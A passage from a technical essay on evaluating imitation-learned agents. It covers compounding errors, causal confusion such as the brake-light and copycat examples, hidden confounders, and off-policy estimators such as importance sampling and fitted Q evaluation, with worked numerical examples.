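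They also trained policies on one of these difficult systems. During a single training run, a policy's error on held-out data fell while its performance when it acted got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system absorbed random disturbances but not a correction that was consistently wrong.

These are worst cases, and the figure of 1.05 applies to the constructed example, not to cars. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid exponential error growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the agent commits to several actions before looking again. If the system settles by itself, an error can fade before the agent reacts to it. Another is a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can depend on the situation. A third is to collect demonstrations that spread out around the usual path. With enough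 spread, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth even if the system would be unstable without the expert.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how to create that spread by adding noise to some of the expert's runs. The expert then has to correct small deviations, and the log records those corrections. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose for ALVINN.

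Chunking may help because it makes the policy act on older observations, rather than because it groups actions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares it with a policy that chooses one action at a time from an older observation, and finds the same reduction in worst-case growth. With chunks of k actions, the limit falls from about 2ᵀ to about (k + 1) raised to the power T/k. For T = 100 and k = 10, it falls from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, a huge improvement but still too high to guarantee that errors stay small.

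Compounding may matter less in practice than in these estimates. Zeng and colleagues tested robot policies with more training data and with added noise, both of which should reduce compounding. If executing several actions at a time helped mainly by limiting compounding, its advantage should have largely disappeared, but it changed only modestly. Whether the demonstrator had relied on earlier observations mattered more. Compounding was a major factor only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations.

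Many robot systems avoid continuous outputs by dividing each movement into fixed steps, such as whole degrees. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that log loss then works well and that the effect of rounding doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the run. Their result requires a stable system and a policy whose action probabilities change gradually from one situation to the next. More data can't remove the rounding error, and a rounding scheme that looks accurate on the expert's data can still violate the requirement of gradual change.

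### When the lower loss is the worse choice

The machinery between a policy and the world also affects how errors grow. Many robot policies output a target position, and a controller moves each joint towards it. The usual kind acts like a spring and a damper: a stiffer spring pulls harder towards the target, and more damping slows the movement. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a limit on the chance that the robot strays more than a distance r from the expert's path during a run:

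chance of failure ≤ 2m(T + 1) × exp(−r² / [2m × G × (L + slack)])

Here m is the number of joints and L is the *validation loss*, the average squared error on held-out data. G measures how strongly the controller turns errors in the policy's targets into position errors. The slack allows for larger errors in use than on the held-out data. Since G multiplies the loss, a policy with half the loss has a worse limit if its G is more than twice as large, with the slack held in proportion.

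For a single joint, the long-run variance of the position error is proportional to stiffness divided by damping. In a simulation with identical errors in the targets, Seo doubled the stiffness and halved the damping, and the failure rate rose from 1 percent to 75 percent.

Seo then used the same expert movements to train separate policies for four controller settings on a simulated robot arm that picks up a can. Failure means the joints strayed too far from the expert's path, not necessarily that the arm dropped the can.

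| Controller | Validation loss | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, strong damping | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, strong damping | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, weak damping | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, weak damping | 0.270 | 89.3% |

As with comma.ai's steering policies, the policy with the lowest error on held-out data performed worst. To estimate how much small errors grew, Seo gave each trained policy a small push and measured how far the arm deviated. Seo then multiplied the square of that deviation by the policy's error near its own path, and the result ranked the four settings correctly.

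The product is good for ranking settings, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. The theory assumes that the motion is approximately linear and that errors are independent between steps, and both assumptions can fail when the agent makes contact with objects or drifts into unfamiliar situations. The slack would also have to cover any increase in error caused by the agent's own drift, which the engineer can't measure from held-out data. The push test avoids part of this problem because it measures how the running system responds, so the engineer can't do it with the log alone.

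## Testing whether the agent responds to the human's reasons

An agent can choose the same action as the human for the wrong reason, which is called causal confusion. This has little effect on agreement with logged human choices, because the right and wrong reasons nearly always appear together in the log. Once the agent acts, its own choices can lead to situations where only one of them is present.

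### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two driving policies that learn from pictures taken inside a car. One is given the whole picture, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because it has learned to brake for pedestrians, whereas the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

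To see how the first policy could get a high score, suppose a driver makes 10,000 decisions and brakes on 50 occasions, for ten decisions each time. At every decision, the light shows whether she was braking one decision earlier.

| Moment | Decisions | Light | Driver | Rule: brake if the light is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to brake | 50 | off | brakes | wrong |
| Keeps braking | 450 | on | brakes | right |
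| Releases the brake | 50 | on | doesn't brake | wrong |
| Keeps driving | 9,450 | off | doesn't brake | right |

The rule agrees with the human's choices 99 percent of the time. If it controlled the car, it would never brake, because the brake light stays off until something presses the brake.

De Haan and colleagues explain the error with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's action. Others run from the previous moment, including the driver's previous action, to everything the camera sees now. The light and the driver's next action are therefore correlated in the log, although no arrow connects them. When the agent drives, the previous action is its own, so the light reflects the agent's behavior instead of the driver's.

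Causal theory has a notation for this difference. P(brake | light on) is how often the driver brakes when the light happens to be on, which the log shows is 450 times in 500, or 90 percent. P(brake | do(light on)) is how often she would brake if someone switched the light on at random moments. She would ignore it and brake at her usual rate of 5 percent. An agent that acts needs this second number, which the log doesn't give.

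### More information, worse driving

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, moving a simulated one-legged robot, and playing three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they performed the tasks themselves, the networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never did as well. In *Pong*, the network given the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also a lower game score.

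De Haan and colleagues added that clue themselves. As a more natural case, they cite *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, in which Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained driving networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The expert was the game's own navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. Each network saw the view ahead and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's own recent path. Wang and colleagues then tested the networks in eight places absent from the training data.

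| Overhead plan | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car, no history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car, history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top, no history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top, history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues call the first column perplexity but describe it as cross entropy, the average log loss. A fall from 0.989 to 0.834 means the typical probability given to the expert's action rose from about 37 to 43 percent. The network that predicted better drove about half as far between interventions and collided nearly twice as often. In the north-up versions, which de Haan and colleagues don't reproduce, the network that predicted better also drove worse.

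The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. An intervention means the game's navigation system took over because the car had got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, so many collisions don't count as interventions. Wang and colleagues give no unit for the distance between interventions. If it is metres, it doesn't match the next column, where 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would put them about 77 metres apart. The collision counts also varied widely between runs.

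### Copying the last action

A car's recent path is useful to a driver, but it can harm a policy trained to imitate one. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) suggest that the policy uses the path to infer the expert's last action, then repeats it. They call this the copycat problem, and expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs.

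In their example, a driver stopped at a red light holds the brake until the light turns green and then accelerates. If she waits for 30 seconds and drives for another 30, making twenty decisions a second, a policy that repeats her previous action is wrong once in 1,200 decisions. It agrees with her 99.9 percent of the time, but if it controlled the car, it would keep braking after the light turned green.

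Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robots. They gave each policy the current and previous observations, then trained a small network to predict each of the policy's actions from the nine actions before it. In all six tasks, the copies were more predictable than the experts. The prediction error for the copy was about an eighth of the expert's for the one-legged robot and less than a thirtieth for the humanoid. The more a copy's predictability exceeded its expert's, the worse it tended to perform. One two-legged robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement instead of bending, and some copies of a running robot never started to move.

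Giving a policy the car's speed can have the same effect as giving it a record of past actions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator, using a camera image and the car's speed as inputs. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary at the next moment. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

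The researchers couldn't remove the speed input, because a policy needs it to decide when to speed up or slow down. Instead, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visible evidence such as traffic lights and free space. Some cars still failed to move, but in a new town with new weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic, it rose only from 54 to 56 percent.

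### Would more data cure it?

Codevilla and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, from 2 to 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still, and in most conditions the policy trained on only 10 hours performed best. Their explanation is that extra hours of ordinary driving add many more examples of common behaviour and few of anything else.

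Spencer and colleagues nevertheless argue that the problem is one of data, not causes. A confounder distorts what someone can learn from data only if the data omit it, and Spencer and colleagues find no such omission in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, which record both the previous situation and the previous action. The 90 and 5 percent in the brake-light example differ because both are calculated without regard to the pedestrians. For a given view of the pedestrians, the driver's choice is the same whether the light came on by itself or someone switched it on. A flexible enough policy could learn this from enough moments like the 100 when she started or stopped braking.

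On this view, behaviour cloning finds the right policy if the data are unlimited and include every relevant situation. When it fails, the cause is too little data or a policy too limited to represent the human's. The policy then relies on inputs that predict the human's choices well in the log but that its own actions will change, so the failure is a form of covariate shift. Codevilla and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this view, because their extra hours of data added little variety.

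Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case that they say no amount of data can fix. They start with a trained robot policy, leave it unchanged, and add a small network that corrects its movements. The small network learns from moments when a human operator took over. Its target is the difference between the two actions:

correction = operator's action − base policy's action

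Suppose the base policy would move a joint by 10 degrees and the operator moved it by 12. The small network should output the difference, 2. If it receives the base policy's action as an input, it can produce the "−10" by copying that input with the sign reversed. It must then infer the 12 from the camera images, which means learning the operator's whole task from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction this way and learning the operator's action are identical problems for any training set and any measure of error. The copying is therefore part of the exact solution and does not result from limited data.

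The base policy succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials on a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target. Adding a correction network that didn't receive the base action raised success to 95 percent. Adding one that received the base action lowered success to 40 percent, and in many of the failures the gripper hovered over the target until time ran out. The gap between the two networks is large, although there were few trials.

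This is weaker evidence against Spencer and colleagues than it seems. The theorem covers only the unusual case in which the target contains one of the inputs, and it doesn't show that the exact solution is bad. A large network with unlimited takeovers would learn the operator's actions correctly, cancel the base policy and perform well. The harm arises because a small network has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers, and Spencer and colleagues blame the same shortage of data and capacity. Under either explanation, Guo and colleagues are right to advise that removing an input can help where collecting more of the same data would not.

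Robots that need a memory offer a more direct test. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that a robot can't complete from its present view alone, such as entering a password on buttons that don't show which ones it has already pressed. They found that the main obstacle was poor coverage of the possible histories, meaning the sequences of past observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Even with two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million possible 20-step histories. Human demonstrators supply a narrow selection of these, with few mistakes and few corrections.

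One of their experiments shows that held-out scores can improve while the agent gets worse at its task. For the password task, they trained the network to output how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which it needed to know to choose the next action. Its outputs became more accurate on held-out expert demonstrations. On the robot's own runs, however, their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and success at the task fell from 55.5 to 19.0 percent.

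The network relied less on accidental features of the history when it had to predict 50 actions ahead instead of 10. Mark and colleagues also replaced the full history with a few key moments, such as each button press, which a separate vision-language model picked out. Runs that differ only in unimportant details then give the policy similar inputs, so the same demonstrations cover more of the situations it will encounter. On four real tasks, success rates were 70 percent higher than with the best alternative.

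Their results support Spencer and colleagues' account of the cause, since better coverage helped and a better training target did not. The results also show why collecting "enough varied data" can be unrealistic when the input includes a long history. Both sides agree that a good score on held-out demonstrations doesn't rule the problem out, and this matters more than their dispute to someone judging a finished agent.

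### When the human saw something the agent cannot

Spencer and colleagues accept that a true *hidden confounder* would cause failures even with unlimited data. A hidden confounder is something missing from the log that influenced both the human's action and what followed. For example, the remembered pothole under the puddle affected both where the driver steered and whether the car was damaged.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the speeds and positions of the cars. The driver also watches the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In the paper's simplified version, the traffic is in one of two states, the tail light is on or off, and the driver has two possible actions. Which action is right depends on whether the traffic state and the light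 match. The driver sees both and always chooses correctly.

The light matches the traffic state half the time, whatever that state is. In the drone's log, the driver therefore chooses each action half the time in every visible situation. A policy that reproduces these frequencies perfectly chooses between the actions at random, with equal probability, and is right half the time. More footage would only make the 50 percent estimate more precise.

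An assessor would notice this case, because the agent agrees with the driver only half the time, no more often than a coin toss would. Hidden confounders are harder to detect when they rarely affect decisions, such as when a driver pulls over for an unrecorded siren in one decision out of a thousand.

An agent can sometimes match the human's performance by imitation even when some information is hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues prove two results about when this is possible. In the simpler one, it is enough that the agent observes everything that directly influenced the human's choice and that no hidden confounder affected that choice. Ordinary behaviour cloning is then sound, given enough data.

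The more general result applies when the agent sees less than the human did. It uses a causal graph that includes the hidden factors:

1. Choose a set Z of the agent's inputs.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action, so that the action no longer affects anything.
3. Check whether the action and the outcome are now independent, given Z.

If some set Z passes, a policy that copies how often the human chose each action for each value of Z will match the human's performance. If no set passes, the graph alone can't guarantee a match. The test checks whether the human's choice carries information about the outcome beyond what Z contains and what the action itself causes. In the motorway example, the choice does carry such information, because it reveals the state of the tail light, which affects which action is safe. Suppose instead that a driver always picks the left of two equally good lanes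 on Mondays, and the log has no dates. The day influences the choice but not the outcome, so a policy that picks lanes at the recorded frequencies does just as well.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to sequences of decisions and proves that it is still necessary. The condition sometimes requires the agent to ignore an input it has. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the condition to a simulated walking robot in a maze, which may use inputs such as position, joint angles and velocities, but not a misleading compass. The paper also finds that a policy can come close to the expert when the full condition fails, although this is not guaranteed.

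The weak point is the graph. The log can't show whether the graph is complete, so someone who knows the job has to say what the human could see, hear or remember. Hospital records have the same gap, which affects the estimates of sepsis treatment in the next section.

Giving the agent the missing information once it is in use may not solve the problem. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that can then see a factor the log omits. Suppose a carer chooses which arm to dress first based on which one is injured, and the log shows "left first" for 70 percent of patients but doesn't mention the injuries. She may have started with the injured arm if 70 percent of patients had injured left arms, or with the healthy arm if 30 percent did. An agent that doesn't know which share is correct could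 learn the opposite of her rule and choose the wrong arm for every patient.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen when the hidden factor affects how good an action is but not what happens next. They also prove that imitation remains possible if the factor doesn't affect how good the actions are and the log includes every value of the factor that the agent will meet.

An agent can sometimes infer the missing factor from past observations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) recommends policies that use history for this purpose. A driving agent without a microphone might infer a siren from the cars ahead pulling over. But adding history can introduce another fault, because it also lets the policy copy its last action.

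### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model that watches many rounds correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

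Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It predicts that the expert is equally likely to pick either box, so it picks one at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns a probability of one to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is still one half.

The error can survive contrary evidence. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. At the start, the model gives each machine a 20 percent chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should be:

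0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8 percent

If it also counts its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies each term by the chance that the expert would have picked machine 3:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33 percent

The model now rates the machine higher than it did before playing, even though the machine did not pay out. In one run of 20 rounds, such a model chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on machine 2 in another run and on machine 1 in a third. When the model learned only from the results of its choices, it ended up favouring machine 1 in all three runs.

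The correct calculation treats the agent's own actions as interventions, in the sense of the do notation above. Ortega and colleagues point out that language models have the same problem. Text from a well-informed person is evidence about the world, and a model that continues its own text may treat what it wrote as evidence too. A software agent that imitates a fraud investigator could mark an account as suspicious on a guess, read the mark a few steps later, and become more confident that the account is fraudulent.

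As in the copycat problem, the agent tends to repeat itself, but fitting the log better doesn't fix this, because the model already predicted the expert correctly. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert in each sequence knew something the log omits. Their solution is to let the agent act during training and have the expert say what they would have done at each step, so an expert must be available. The effect is small when the agent's observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

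### Masking or swapping a suspected cue

The log can still provide some evidence about an agent's reasons. The simplest test is to change one input and leave the rest alone. In the brake-light example, an engineer could edit the light out of every picture and count how many of the policy's choices change. The driver would have acted the same way without the light, so the count should be close to zero. For the rule that follows the light, the count would be 500, the number of decisions made with the light on.

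Swapping the cue is usually better than blanking it out, because a blank patch is unfamiliar and may change the policy's behavior even if the policy doesn't use the cue. The engineer can replace the dashboard with one from another moment of the same drive, so that both parts of the picture look normal.

Removing real objects has the same weakness. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other, with six irrelevant cubes nearby. When they removed the six cubes, performance dropped sharply. The policy may have been using the cubes as landmarks, or the emptier scene may have been too different from its training scenes.

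A policy can pass a masking test and still rely on the wrong cues. Engineers mask only the cues they suspect, and few people would have suspected that the network driving Pomerleau's van was steering by the ditch. Masking a cue may also leave the same information available elsewhere in the input. With the brake light hidden, for example, two successive pictures still show that the car is slowing down.

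A failed test can also mislead. Drivers use their speed to make decisions, so a policy isn't necessarily wrong if its choices change with the speed reading. The engineer has to know whether the human's choice would have changed too.

### Scoring the moments when the human changed action

An engineer can also calculate the agreement rate using only the decisions where the human changed action. For the brake-light rule, this leaves 100 decisions, and the score falls from 99 percent to zero. The copycat at the red light also scores zero. The engineer doesn't need to guess which cue the policy is using, as long as the fault makes the policy repeat the previous action.

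Moments when the human's action stays the same need a separate score, since a policy that changed its action at every step would score well if only the changes were counted. At twenty decisions a second, a policy that brakes a quarter of a second before the driver is marked wrong on five decisions, even though braking earlier may be safer. Allowing a short window around each change avoids this penalty, but the engineer should choose the window before seeing the results.

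Changes are rare, so the uncertainty is large. By the 3/n rule, a policy that matches all of 100 independent changes could still miss about 3 percent of future ones.

The larger gap is that every change in the log follows a history the human produced. Mark and colleagues' password robot could interpret such histories accurately but failed when it acted on its own. Wen and colleagues' measure compares how predictable the agent's actions are with how predictable the human's are. It can detect this kind of repetition, but only after the agent has run. Neither test detects changes the human should have made but didn't.

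### Asking the human about altered inputs

The most direct way to find out whether the human used a cue is to change the cue and see whether her choice changes. An engineer can show the driver the same street with the brake light on and off, and ask what she would do each time. If her answer stays the same but the policy's output changes, the policy depends on the light in a way that she doesn't.

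De Haan and colleagues developed an efficient version of this. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Each subset represented a different guess about what the expert used, and 30 inputs give more than a billion subsets. They asked the expert only about the situations where these guesses disagreed most. For the hill-climbing car and the one-legged robot, they identified the true causes with a small number of queries. A standard method, in which the expert also answers queries about situations the agent gets into, needed hundreds of queries to do as well on the first task and tens of thousands on the second.

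On the Atari games, the queries didn't work. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert was a poor guide to the game score, which is the original problem again. Letting the candidate policies play and comparing their scores worked better. In *Pong*, the policy selected this way ignored the printed number and tracked the ball and paddles. This approach suits a game or simulator but would be dangerous on a public road.

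The method also depends on inputs that separate the possible causes. When de Haan and colleagues changed the hill-climbing car's inputs so that each mixed several quantities, the results got worse. A camera image also mixes quantities, and an engineer who can't separate the light from the rest of the dashboard can't test the light's effect on its own.

People's answers also have limits. A driver looking at a still picture in an office has no sense of speed and nothing at stake, and may describe what she ought to do instead of what she does. She also can't comment on anything the picture leaves out.

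To test whether the driver relied on information the agent lacks, the engineer can give her exactly what the agent receives, with no sound, no memory of the road and no view to the side, and ask her to repeat her recorded decisions. If she often can't, she probably relied on something the agent lacks. Success is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because she may remember the drive, so a second driver who knows the job but not the route would be a better subject. Even then, the test covers only the situations in the log, so it can't show that drivers respond to sirens if none sounded during the recording.

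## Estimating outcomes from logs of human decisions

An agreement rate uses only the human's choices from the log, but many logs also record outcomes, such as whether a patient survived. Off-policy evaluation uses those outcomes to estimate how much harm would have followed if the agent had made the decisions. This estimate is more useful than an agreement rate for deciding whether to let an agent act, but it is harder to obtain because the log has an outcome only for the action the human took.

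### One decision per patient

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same infection. For each patient, a doctor made a single decision, whether to give a drug. Doctors gave it to 20 percent of mild cases and 90 percent of severe ones.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 640 | 64 | 10% |
| Severe, treated | 180 | 72 | 40% |
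| Severe, untreated | 20 | 12 | 60% |

An agent that treats nobody agrees with the doctors on 66 percent of patients, while an agent that treats everyone agrees on only 34 percent. Treating nobody also looks better on raw death rates, since 11.5 percent of untreated patients died, against 23.5 percent of treated ones. Both comparisons are misleading because doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who were already more likely to die. Among equally ill patients, those who got the drug did better.

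A fairer estimate lets each treated patient stand in for untreated patients who were equally ill. Doctors treated one mild case in five, so each treated mild patient counts as five. Dividing by the share who received each option gives:

deaths if everyone is treated = 8 / 0.2 + 72 / 0.9 = 120

deaths if nobody is treated = 64 / 0.8 + 12 / 0.1 = 200

Under the doctors' care, 156 patients died. Therefore, 36 fewer would have died under the agent that agreed with the doctors less often, and 44 more would have died under the agent that agreed with them more often.

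This works only if the log includes the information the doctors acted on. If it omits the severity of each case, severity is a hidden confounder, and the calculation again gives the misleading death rates, which make treating nobody look best. The doctors must also have sometimes chosen each action that the agent would choose. If they had treated every severe case, the log would contain no outcome for leaving one untreated. Even in this example, 120 of the 200 estimated deaths come from 12 patients.

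### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this kind of reweighting *importance sampling*. For a run of T decisions, the weight of each recorded run is a product of ratios:

weight = Π agent(aₜ | sₜ) / human(aₜ | sₜ), for t from 1 to T

estimated harm per run = (1/n) × Σ weight × harm

Here agent(a | s) and human(a | s) are the probabilities that the agent and the human take action a in situation s, and n is the number of recorded runs. The estimate is right on average if the human's probabilities are correct and are above zero for every action the agent might take. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) note in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that the method works well for single decisions, such as which news article to recommend. But on long runs, the spread of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, a problem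 called the curse of horizon.

Suppose an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, and the human takes that action with probability 0.9 at each step. A recorded run counts toward the estimate only if the human took the agent's action at every step, because a single mismatch gives the run a weight of zero.

| Decisions per run | Expected matching runs in 10,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
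| 10 | 3,487 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 52 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 37,649 |

With 50 decisions per run, the estimate depends on about 52 of the 10,000 runs. If none of those 52 ended in harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6 percent on the harm rate, and the other 9,948 runs don't lower that limit. One harmful run among the 52 would raise the estimate from zero to 1.9 percent. With 100 decisions per run, there is a 77 percent chance that no run matches the agent's choices throughout, and the estimated harm is then zero however dangerous the agent is.

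High agreement increases the number of matching runs. If the human took the agent's action 99 percent of the time, about 6,050 of the 10,000 runs of 50 decisions would match. But if each run had 1,000 decisions, the expected number of matches would again be less than one.

The example also assumes that the human's choices vary at random within each situation. If all the disagreements came from situations where the human never takes the agent's action, such as the one with the oncoming lorry on the narrow bridge, more runs wouldn't help.

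### Effective sample size

The size of the log can hide how little of it an estimate uses. The *effective sample size* is a warning sign that an assessor can calculate from the weights:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

The effective sample size of 52 equally weighted runs is 52. If one run has a weight of 1,000 and 99 others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.2, so a single run almost entirely determines the estimate.

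A small effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a large one is weaker evidence in its favour. The formula can't detect a hidden confounder, and it uses only logged runs, so it may miss a rare one that would have had a huge weight.

Other versions of importance sampling make better use of the data. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes and makes it steadier, but adds some bias. *Marginalised importance sampling* estimates d_agent from the recorded transitions between situations, then weights each situation by d_agent(s) / d_human(s), which is how often the agent would visit it relative to the human. The human therefore no longer has to match the agent through a complete run. Yin and colleagues show that the squared error grows with the square or cube of the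 horizon instead of exponentially, provided that the number of distinct situations is limited and the human has visited all the ones the agent would reach.

### Fitted Q evaluation

An analyst can also predict outcomes instead of reweighting them. Let Q(s, a) be the total harm to expect after taking action a in situation s and then leaving every later decision to the agent. *Fitted Q evaluation* estimates Q by working backwards from the end of the run:

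target for Q(s, a) = harm at this step + Σ agent(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′), summed over a′

Here s′ is the next recorded situation and a′ is an action the agent might take there.

1. The analyst fits a model that predicts the harm at the last decision from the situation and the action.
2. For the decision before it, the target is the recorded harm plus the model's prediction for what the agent would do next.
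3. The analyst fits a model to these targets and repeats the process back to the first decision.
4. The average prediction for the agent's first action is the estimated harm per run.

The hospital example has only one step. The model would learn the four death rates. Applying the rates for treated patients to 800 mild and 200 severe cases again gives 120 deaths.

This method can learn from every recorded decision, even in runs where the human and agent later differed. But the model has to be flexible enough to represent Q, and the log has to cover the situations and actions involved. Where people seldom took the agent's action, the model has to extrapolate, and the estimate for the preceding step is then fitted to that extrapolation. If each step multiplied the error by 1.5, an error of 0.001 would exceed 3 after 20 steps.

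A different method can't always avoid this growth, as Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved. They assumed that an analyst describes each situation and action with d known features, and that Q is an exact weighted sum of those features for every policy. They also assumed that the data cover the features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression then gives a good estimate from a modest amount of data. For T decisions, they constructed problems in which every method needs a number of samples of at least the order of:

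(d/2)ᵀ

With ten features, any method needs at least about 10 million samples for 10 decisions, and 95 trillion for 20, to reliably estimate the policy's value even roughly, ignoring a constant factor.

The result of Wang and colleagues is a worst case. They describe two ways to avoid it: the situations in the log can be close to those the agent would meet, or the features can satisfy much stronger conditions. Their result is compatible with the slower error growth that Yin and colleagues describe, because a log can cover every feature well and still lack the situations the agent would reach. An assessor may not be able to tell from the log alone whether either condition holds.

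### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust estimation* starts with a predicted outcome and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is:

estimate = average of [predicted harm of the agent's action + weight × (actual harm − predicted harm of the human's action)]

Suppose the hospital's model wrongly predicts that 20 percent of treated severe patients die, when 40 percent do. Its estimate for treating everyone is then 80 deaths. Among the 180 severe patients whom doctors treated, the model predicts 36 deaths, but 72 died. Dividing the 36 unpredicted deaths by 0.9 gives 40, and adding 40 to the estimate brings it back to 120.

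If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the differences average out to zero and the estimate is still correct. The method gets its name because only one of the two parts has to be right. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, consider it a natural default for single decisions.

For a run of decisions, the same correction applies at every step:

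DRₜ = V(sₜ) + ratioₜ × [harmₜ + DRₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

V(s) is the predicted harm if the agent acts from situation s onwards, and the ratio is agent(a | s) / human(a | s) at that step. The better the predictions, the less the weights have to correct. But the ratios still multiply along the run, so in the worst case the error grows exponentially with the run's length, as in importance sampling. A hidden confounder can also bias both the predictions and the weights. If the hospital's data left out how severe each case was, both would make the drug look harmful.

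### Tests with known answers

The direct way to check these estimators is to test them on policies whose true performance is known. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) did this with simulated robots and other control tasks in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. They ran 10 to 96 policies per task, at least 1,000 times each, then tested whether the estimators could reproduce those results from logs.

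No estimator came close to a perfect score on any measure. When the logs had broad coverage and the policies had learned from those logs, the correlation between the policies' estimated and true rankings was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.25 on harder data, which included human demonstrations and narrow sets of behaviour.

The methods typically failed in different ways. When one version of fitted Q evaluation did badly, it greatly overestimated the worst policies, which is the most dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to let an agent act. A learned simulator sometimes gave every policy nearly the same score. Importance sampling did poorly on the easier data but ranked policies better than fitted Q evaluation on the harder data, so an assessor couldn't simply pick the method with the best average result.

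These results date from 2021, and later methods have done better. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained several models of how the environment responds to actions and ran the policy in all of them. On standard simulated robot tasks, their estimates had less than a quarter of the average error of fitted Q evaluation. After calibration, the true performance always fell within the predicted range.

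Fellows and colleagues also point out that earlier estimators generally needed live runs to tune their settings, which makes them less useful to a hospital that wants the estimate before the agent treats anyone. Their own method needs no live runs, but they tested it on simulated robots whose positions and speeds were fully recorded, whereas hospital records leave out much of what doctors see.

### The AI Clinician

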